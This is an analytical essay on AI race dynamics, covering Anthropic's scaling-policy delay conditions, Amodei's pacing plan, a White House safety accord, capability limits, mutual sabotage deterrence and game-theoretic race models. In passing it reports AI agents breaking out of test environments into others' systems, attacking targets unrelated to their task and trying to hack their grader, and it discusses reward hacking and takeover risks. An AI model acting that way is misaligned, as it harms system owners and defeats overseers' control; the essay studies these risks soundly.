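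### When Anthropic would still delay

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should have to make a strong argument that the system won't lead to catastrophe. The argument would have to cover theft by the most capable states, misuse by the developer's chief executive, and dangerous goals in the AI.

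Anthropic promises projects including ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of alignment, and regular public reports on risk. It expects to do better than its competitors, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

The company's reason is that if a careful developer stopped while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That might well be true, but it is also a convenient argument. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use it, and if all of them do, none will stop.

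Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. An appendix to the policy covers the first three situations in the table below. In the table, "highly capable" means able to double the pace of AI progress in the way just described. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the appendix omits the fourth situation, which he considers the most likely.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
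|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it can |
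| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor takes weaker precautions | Nothing specific | Not stated |

The promise to delay while leading is a small version of Plan C, and it is also limited by the size of the lead. If Anthropic finished a highly capable model four months before its nearest rival, and considered a lead of less than a month insignificant, it would have up to three months to make its case for safety. If the work needed six months, the promise would lapse halfway through. If the rival were only a month behind, as OpenBrain's American competitors are in the AI Futures Project's closer race, Anthropic would not have to delay at all.

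The standard of evidence makes a delay even less likely. Companies keep their strongest models private, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close, and without it Anthropic has no obligation to wait. The promise to match careful competitors also no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If five frontier competitors each independently had an 80 percent chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all five would do so would be only about one in three.

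Anthropic also decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong enough. Mowshowitz sees the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time and a model doesn't have to pass any fixed test before release. He is especially worried that Anthropic has dropped the measures meant to keep it physically able to pause, because a company that hasn't prepared to pause may never seriously consider pausing.

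That criticism matters more than the fact that Anthropic kept building stronger models all year. A company following Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap would not slow down yet either, because it would save its lead until its AIs could do most of the safety research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expected that AI able to automate research might arrive as soon as early 2027. Its promise to delay therefore applied to a situation it didn't think it had reached. Until it reaches that situation, outsiders can judge its willingness to delay only by how well it prepares.

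On that measure the record is mixed. By April Anthropic had started the ambitious security projects on its list. It had also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to its rivals' recklessness, the board and the trust both have to agree. The company also has to explain how its precautions compare with its rivals' and what it has done to get governments to act. None of this would stop determined leaders, but it would make it harder for them to use the race as an excuse without anyone noticing.

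Anthropic's clearest act of restraint that spring was the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which delayed sales to the public by about two months. The company continued its research, but a pause for alignment would have to slow that research.

Anthropic asked for other developers to be bound too. It thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer, deciding which ones must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic would then no longer be judging its own safety arguments, and it would lose its reason for not stopping. This arrangement would need a government willing to impose it, at least on companies that refused.

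### Amodei's case for slowing down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies backed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown. They wanted the means to slow down later, and they addressed the government instead of their own employers. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work on the next model. But developers need these employees, and a chief executive who wanted to slow down would now know that many of them would support it.

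Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI, and that this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

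His other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei was struck by how the agents, as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He rejected the idea that this was only OpenAI's problem, since milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

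Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when thousands signed an open letter calling for one. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant faults, and he believes that another year or two of work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Greenblatt and Larsen make the same argument for saving a lead until late, though Amodei thinks the time to start slowing down has already come.

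His plan has three parts, which the world needn't carry out strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
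- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to do only the first part alone, and Amodei asked governments to make other frontier companies do the same. That commitment is a real change in behaviour. An evaluator who can watch training could notice problems that a company would miss or prefer not to mention, and rivals are more likely to believe a promise that somebody independent is checking. But the evaluators' presence alone would not slow Anthropic down. They would check whether the company kept its commitments, and its commitments to delay cover only the two situations in its scaling policy.

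Amodei wants any actual limits on speed to bind other companies as well. He thinks coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead over China. Such a slowdown could therefore last only about as long as that lead, unless China slowed down too.

This makes it difficult for Amodei to get the year or two he wants. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the American industry halted. American companies could therefore get about one year, but using all of it would leave them with no lead. Getting two years would require China's cooperation or a much larger lead. Extra chips would help somewhat if, as Parrack argues, they make pacing feasible. But Amodei's plan is only partly a path without international cooperation, because it begins with one company and one country and may not be enough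 until other countries join.

### How rivals, critics and the president responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all quickly endorsed Amodei's call, according to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026). If the leaders of four rival developers all want to slow down, the main obstacle may be that they don't trust each other. But one would also expect them to agree if each preferred a joint slowdown and had no intention of going first.

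OpenAI does not seem to be slowing down. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the company used its developer conference on September 29 to announce a range of products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu adds that while Altman was speaking, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings gave the executives a chance to be careful while giving up fairly little, and by the newspaper's account they didn't take it.

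Altman also said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company without public shareholders may find it easier to give up revenue for safety. But at the same time OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will presumably want a return too.

Anthropic was under similar pressure. Its leaked prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Investors hoping for that would probably object if Anthropic let a competitor pass it. The prospectus also warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence of restraint than Amodei's essay.

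Critics objected to the call for pacing for different reasons. Leavy thought it would let China win the race. Lifland, who wants a slowdown, thought a year or two would be far too short. Chen's concern is competition between companies. The largest developers could use the call to become the obvious choice to write the safety rules, and they could easily afford to comply with rules that might ruin a smaller company. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

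The worry about monopoly is strongest where companies would set the limits themselves. Customers usually suffer when rivals agree to hold back their products, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. A law that applied only to the largest developers would be less worrying, because it would burden frontier companies and not their smaller competitors. New York's RAISE Act does this by setting a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Anthropic also recommends in its scaling policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens, though it would still benefit if the rules suited its own way of working.

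This need for government support made the president's view very important, and Donald Trump did not want limits. He had resisted calls for new safety rules and thought AI companies should police themselves. On September 29 he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expected to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. By then, Trump's supporters were often attacking Amodei. Any binding agreement among the companies that autumn would have to be on terms Trump liked.

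### The White House Accord

Later that day Trump and the leaders of six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is about present systems as well as future ones that might surpass humans.

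The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. It describes four layers of control that a company should have if it trains and releases frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to make sure that models don't hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
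2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The language about hacking is a response to recent events at three of the six companies. Besides OpenAI's incident, Meta had disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other people's systems without permission.

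The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and said they would follow them either way. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its reported terms include no penalty for a company that ignores it and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

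The accord comes closest to restraint in requiring companies to fix the problems they find. If an auditor discovered that a model was scheming and a remedy took six months to develop, a company that took this promise seriously might have to wait. But the reported terms do not require it to stop training or withdraw the model in the meantime, and its own board would decide when the problem was fixed. People at OpenAI raised warnings before its agents broke out. An independent committee might have listened to them when the executives did not, which is a good reason to have one, but someone would still have had to choose caution over speed.

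The accord does more to improve safety practices than to slow development. It extends outside checking, part of Amodei's first proposal, to five more companies, though an occasional auditor would see less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The regular meetings could also produce some of the common standards Amodei wants, but not easily limits on speed while the president opposes such limits. Because the audit reports go to each company's own board, a company wouldn't necessarily learn whether its rivals were being careful, which it would need to know if the main obstacle to slowing down were a lack of trust.

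A company that broke a promise to the president by moving too fast would probably face no informal penalty unless it caused an embarrassing accident. The administration can hurt a company that displeases it, as its treatment of Anthropic in the dispute over military uses of Claude shows. But Basu sums up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and a president who wants companies to press ahead is unlikely to punish one for doing so.

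The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the issue as closer to settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

An accord like this is arguably better than waiting for an international agreement, which might take years or never come. Six rivals signed it on the same day, and they can start hiring auditors without China's agreement. The accord competes with an international agreement only if governments treat it as a reason not to seek one. Audits can show a company that its system is unsafe, while an international agreement could give it time to address the problem without falling behind. Not everyone was content with the audits, and in the same newsletter that covered the accord, Hiscott and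 Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

The signatures are not yet evidence that the companies have changed their behaviour. Some were already doing much of what they promised, since frontier developers commonly test their models for dangerous capabilities. The best evidence of change would be new outside audits at the companies that had done least before, and at least one case in which a board committee delayed a model because of what an auditor found. The accord doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft, which also build AI models, or any developer in China.

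### What a limit on progress would measure

Amodei's plan calls for limits on the rate of progress, but the accord contains none. Even companies that wanted such limits would need an agreed measure of model capability to tell whether their rivals were complying.

One possible measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If it gave the *N* words that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

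(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave one a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely options. A better model predicts text more accurately and has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that models could not go below until their developers had shown that going lower was safe.

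Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. It is a single number that developers can calculate with little compute, and it changes smoothly, so they could lower the floor in small steps. Language models have generally become more useful as their perplexity has fallen. Using perplexity also avoids the problem Anthropic had with its capability levels, where nobody could say for certain whether a model had reached one.

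But a model could become more capable without predicting text any better. A developer could let it work on a problem for a day instead of a minute, give it better tools, or have a thousand copies work together. OpenAI's agents were alarming partly because of what they did as a group, which a measure of how well one copy predicts text would not capture. A developer could also evade the limit by submitting a version of its model that was slightly worse at predicting the test passages and just as good at everything else.

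More seriously, such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at those tasks while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the floor could keep improving its model this way. The result might be more dangerous than having no limit, because a model rewarded for success can also learn to cheat when cheating succeeds. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 becomes misaligned largely because of this kind of training.

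Westover's proposed limit on research compute would cover reinforcement learning along with every other kind of training, and it would be harder to avoid by changing methods. But it wouldn't limit how capable a company's models become, so a company that found a much more efficient method could stay within the limit and still move quickly.

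## What happens to rivals that do not slow down

Even if a leading developer slows down and builds a safe system, a rival that keeps working may finish a dangerous one months or years later. If each hasty project has a 25 percent chance of producing a misaligned system, as in the example of North and South, the chance of at least one failure is 58 percent with three such projects and 76 percent with five.

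The number of AI projects will probably grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) points out that an AI capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, so more actors find it worth having. MIRI's researchers estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that cost $10 billion to train would cost about $41 million five years later, even if chips got no cheaper. The leader therefore has to consider developers who aren't yet in the race as well as its nearest competitor.

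### Four end states

In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways that AIs, after replacing a leading company's staff, might stop anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence.

| End state | What it requires | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The leader gives its alignment method to rivals | A method cheap enough that racing developers choose to use it | Any developer that expects to benefit, at home or abroad |
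| The leader stays ahead for good | Aligned AIs that keep improving faster than everyone else's | Everyone, if the leader can contain whatever rivals build |
| Regulation stops or restrains rivals | A government that is willing to act and can enforce its rules | Developers on that government's territory |
| Sabotage or force stops rivals | The ability to disable projects and survive the response | Any project the leader can find and damage |

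If the alignment method is cheap enough for many developers to adopt, there will be many aligned AIs with different owners. This could still go badly, because an aligned AI may serve an aggressive owner. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AIs that serve their own interests rather than humanity's, and warn that states that don't put power first may lose influence to those that do. They also doubt that an aligned system would necessarily stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A few developers that refused the method could therefore endanger everyone who had adopted it.

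When alignment methods still slow development a lot, rivals who are racing hard will refuse to use them and will probably end up with rogue AI. In Greenblatt and Larsen's second end state, the leader outruns these rivals, but the methods slow the leader down. Suppose it has one month of lead left after the handoff. If its AIs improve at 90 percent of the rival's speed, the rival catches up in ten months. At half the rival's speed, the lead lasts two months. If extra chips made the leader's research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates for American companies, the leader could lose up to 47 percent of its speed to safety work without falling behind.

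Even a growing lead in research doesn't stop a rival from running a dangerous system. The leader would have to turn better software into physical defences, or into enough power to make the rival stop. Theft could end the lead before then, and a nuclear-armed rival might still be able to refuse the leader's demands. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks that speculative new ways of disabling a country's nuclear arsenal would probably miss some of it, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

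The leader might persuade its government to bar everyone else from building advanced AI, or to make every developer use the alignment method despite its cost. Neither rule would bind a foreign project. Both also get harder to enforce as advanced AI gets cheaper to build, because more people want dangerous capabilities than the government is willing to allow, and in Sytsma's economic model this gap keeps widening. Rules that are easy to enforce when only a few companies can afford the computation may fail once thousands can.

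The last end state covers everything from disabling a rival's project to taking over the world. A company that tried this alone would be breaking the law and might start a war involving its country, so sabotage is a more realistic option for a government. Sabotage can reach foreign projects that regulation can't. But a rival can rebuild, hide its next project or strike back, and the leader would have to keep finding new projects for as long as anyone wanted to build one. Rivals can also sabotage the leader, even if it is developing AI carefully.

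### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that states' shared vulnerability to sabotage of their AI projects could restrain them all. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

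Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. The rivals couldn't trust a promise to use the technology peacefully, so they would rather stop the project than wait. A state that expected this response would have less reason to try to build superintelligence.

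They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research fully autonomously rather than help human researchers. This could turn a state's lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. Human oversight would also be minimal, so even that state's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

Mutual assured destruction works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible.

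MAIM restrains states without an agreement because each state relies on its own spies and means of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties. The leader's slowdown then doesn't depend on its goodwill, and its rivals have to slow down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), contrast this with a race, in which each side tries to slow only the other. But MAIM would also stop a careful leader from gaining a permanent lead, since its rivals would fear a safe superintelligence under American orders about as much as an unsafe one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI, not to halt it permanently. A slowdown would leave more time for alignment research, but someone would still have to do the research and get every remaining developer to use it.

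### Detecting a dangerous project

A state can deter only the projects it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, may be poor indicators of how close a rival is to superintelligence. New algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason.

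Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If spies missed a breakthrough, the rival might win before anyone responded. If American spies saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and thought it was trying to build superintelligence, the United States might attack a harmless project. Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has 20 large harmless projects and one dangerous one, and its rival's spies recognise a dangerous project 90 percent of the time and mistake a harmless one for a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. On average they will raise one false alarm and 0.9 correct ones, so more than half of the alarms will be false.

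There might also be little time to check. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that if recursion proved too late a trigger, states could use inspections to agree on an earlier one. That is a reasonable answer, but relying on inspections instead of spying is much closer to arms control.

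Arnold points out that spying to learn how far a rival has got may also uncover secrets that help a country catch up. Each side would therefore have good reason to hide its work or spread false information about it. Better information might not make the race safer either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. It recommends combining verification with some way to share the prize, so that countries are less afraid of coming second.

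### Making the threat believable

States would also have to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research moves towards full automation in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", since no single step looks worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses a similar case, the American policy of deliberate ambiguity about defending Taiwan. But everyone would notice a devastating cyberattack or an attack on Taiwan. If a company quietly let AIs do the last tenth of its research, a foreign government might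 not notice, and the company itself might not regard it as a turning point.

Another criticism, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or carries on and suffers an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because a state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They add that if it also refused to negotiate, it would show its rivals that it meant to dominate them. They make a fair case that sabotage could delay a rival, but this is a weaker claim than deterrence, because the determined state keeps racing and the attacks have to continue.

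The state making the threat also has to be willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. They might not even expect domination. Delaney gives about 70 percent odds that China would come to expect it if the United States pursued superintelligence alone. This is the first of three claims on which Delaney thinks the argument for MAIM rests, so the whole argument must be less likely to hold.

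### Keeping an attack from becoming a war

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's leading AIs were obviously improving themselves very fast. A threat of war is therefore least believable early on, when there would still be time to negotiate, and most believable when both sides are frightened and in a hurry.

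Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with mild interference and increase it gradually, so that each side could see how strongly the other objected before anyone used serious force. They also want states to discuss what they would not tolerate, and to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a company has to secure its models against criminals and terrorists, and better security also keeps out the foreign government that is supposed to be able to stop the project. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to lesser forms of sabotage, only missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

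The United States might reject this vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it protects its AI projects, hides their progress, and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which some officials might be unwilling to give up.

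Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They say states that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage even if nobody calls it MAIM, and clearer signals could prevent some mistakes. This is a convincing reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that a strategy built on threats would be stable. Other researchers at RAND would rely on threats less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's military AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance, combined with resilience, to threats of preventive war. A country can become more resilient without anyone else's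 consent, but like other defences, this doesn't stop a rival from building a misaligned system.

### Who would hold the power

A leader that outruns, outlaws or sabotages every rival also removes most of what could stop it from abusing its position. According to Astral Codex Ten, the default path either ends the world or leads to "permanent techno-oligarchy". Rendall and colleagues argue that although no authority stands above states today, a state with a decisive advantage could place itself above all the others. Successful alignment would not remove this danger, because whoever commanded an obedient AI would no longer need soldiers or officials who might refuse an unjust order.

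One reply is that some winners would be much better than others. Wildeford and Delaney observe that accepting MAIM would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. Someone who expects China to win otherwise may readily prefer American dominance. But choosing it would also mean trusting every later American government, and citizens of a democracy could lose their influence if a few officials controlled an AI that did most of the country's work.

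Another reply is to decide in advance whose instructions the AI will follow. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that it follow instructions from an approved channel, such as a political institution. This could stop a chief executive from privately using the AI to seize power. It would help less if one faction took control of the institution, and people in other countries would have no say unless the institution represented them.

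A leading state might also try to convince others that it would not abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game between State A, which is close to a decisive advantage, and State B, which fears it. State A sends a signal, and State B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it doesn't, State A chooses between exploiting its advantage and leaving State B in peace. State A's gain from exploiting its advantage depends on what kind of state it is and on the signal it sent.

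As an illustration, suppose State B would lose 100 if it were dominated, 40 if it fought a preventive war, and nothing if there were peace. State B then goes to war if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 40 percent. A promise won't lower that estimate much, because an aggressive State A would make the same promise. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that Russia would take any comfort from American assurances. To signal restraint, State A has to do something that only a restrained state would be willing to do, or something that makes exploitation less rewarding later. A convincing signal would probably have to give State B something substantial, such as the right to inspect the AI or a share of what it produces.

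The remaining reply is to preserve the leader's rivals, either by giving them the alignment method or by leaving everyone able to disable everyone else's projects. This answers the objection best, but each additional developer might build a misaligned system. People who mainly fear AI takeover therefore tend to want fewer frontier projects than people who mainly fear tyranny. Plan A's inspections are meant to ease this conflict by making several projects safe at once.

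### Which routes end in a bargain

Only an alignment method that requires few extra resources clearly avoids both a bargain and a dominant power, because rivals adopt it for their own benefit. A leader can also avoid cooperation by staying ahead, but only if its lead grows so large that it no longer needs anyone's consent. That outcome leaves the fewest checks on the leader, and the prospect of it gives rivals their strongest reason to attack before it happens.

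With a smaller advantage, the leader would probably have to negotiate. *AI 2027* ends with a deal in which the American AI, though stronger, shares the future with its misaligned Chinese rival. The AIs in Greenblatt and Larsen's plan might also hold off competitors through a deal instead of sabotage.

A government can regulate dangerous AI projects without an international agreement as long as they are all inside the country. Once one appears abroad, the government has to persuade or coerce the other state into adopting similar rules.

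A stable system of mutual threats involves quite a lot of cooperation, even though a single act of sabotage involves none. Each state has to let the other watch its projects, explain what it would not tolerate, and leave its own data centres exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome this, and present deterrence as a path towards agreements that states can enforce. They think wary states would accept inspections more readily once each could stop the other from cheating. If they are right, MAIM would have to become an agreement in order to last, although it would begin without one.

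## What formal models say about acting alone

Game theorists have tried to work out when a developer would choose to be careful without an agreement. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In the original example of North and South, the only equilibrium is for both to rush. More detailed models let the players differ in capability, watch each other or change speed, and whether a developer chooses to be careful depends heavily on which of these the modeller allows.

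### How a lead limits a leader's caution

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

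Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

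*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or, after simplifying, *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader picks the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the runner-up. That level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is the leader's margin and *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 40 percent.

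Suppose that full precautions delay a team by a certain number of months, and that partial precautions give proportionally less delay and less safety. The margin is then the lead in months divided by the delay from full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when the leader is six months ahead.

| Delay from full precautions | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
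|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0% |
| 2 years | 75% | 50% |
| 10 years | 95% | 90% |

In this model, halving the time that safety takes helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. A faster safety method can therefore substitute for a longer lead, as can anything that makes defeat less frightening. The bottom row also supports Kokotajlo's view that a lead of months would be almost useless if alignment took ten years. But there is no particular reason to expect safety to rise in proportion to time. If most of the benefit came from the first few months of work, a short lead would be worth much more.

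The model's strangest result is that information makes the race more dangerous. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where losing is as bad as disaster and differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as full precautions.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
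| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, but a team that doesn't know where it stands can't react this way. If this is right, publishing accurate estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI could do some harm when the gap is small.

Armstrong and colleagues leave a good deal out of their model. Each team chooses once, without responding to the others. The race ends with the first AI, so a careful leader doesn't have to worry about a reckless rival finishing later. The model also limits how bad a disaster can be, so that for the bitterest enemies it is no worse than losing. This limit matters a lot because a government might hate a rival's victory and still prefer it to extinction.

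### When a leader pauses and its rival doesn't

Roussel and colleagues drop that limit and allow the harm from catastrophe to far exceed the benefit of winning. If the harm is great enough, the leading state pauses even though it knows the other will keep racing, a situation they call "Subversion".

Suppose a leader would win a winner-takes-all contest 88 percent of the time if both states moved at the same pace, and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty illustrated, pausing while the rival races cuts the leader's chance of winning to about 62 percent. It also cuts the risk of catastrophe to less than 6 percent, because only a victory by the rival is now dangerous. Under the model's formulas, the leader prefers to pause if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The rival keeps racing unless it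 thinks catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two figures, the leader pauses alone, which makes the world safer.

If the two states are level, however, neither will pause against a racing rival unless it thinks catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad as winning is good. A larger lead therefore makes a government more willing, as well as more able, to slow down, which is some support for Plan B. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, too, each state chooses only once and the race ends when one of them wins.

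### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up and slow down as often as they like. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest it can go). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, the firms share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

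A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk.

The calculation is simplest when the risk above the threshold is a constant rate λ. A stream of profits that starts at 1, grows at a steady rate and faces a constant risk of ending is worth 1 divided by the discount rate *r*, plus the risk, minus the growth rate. Starting level at the threshold, the two options are worth

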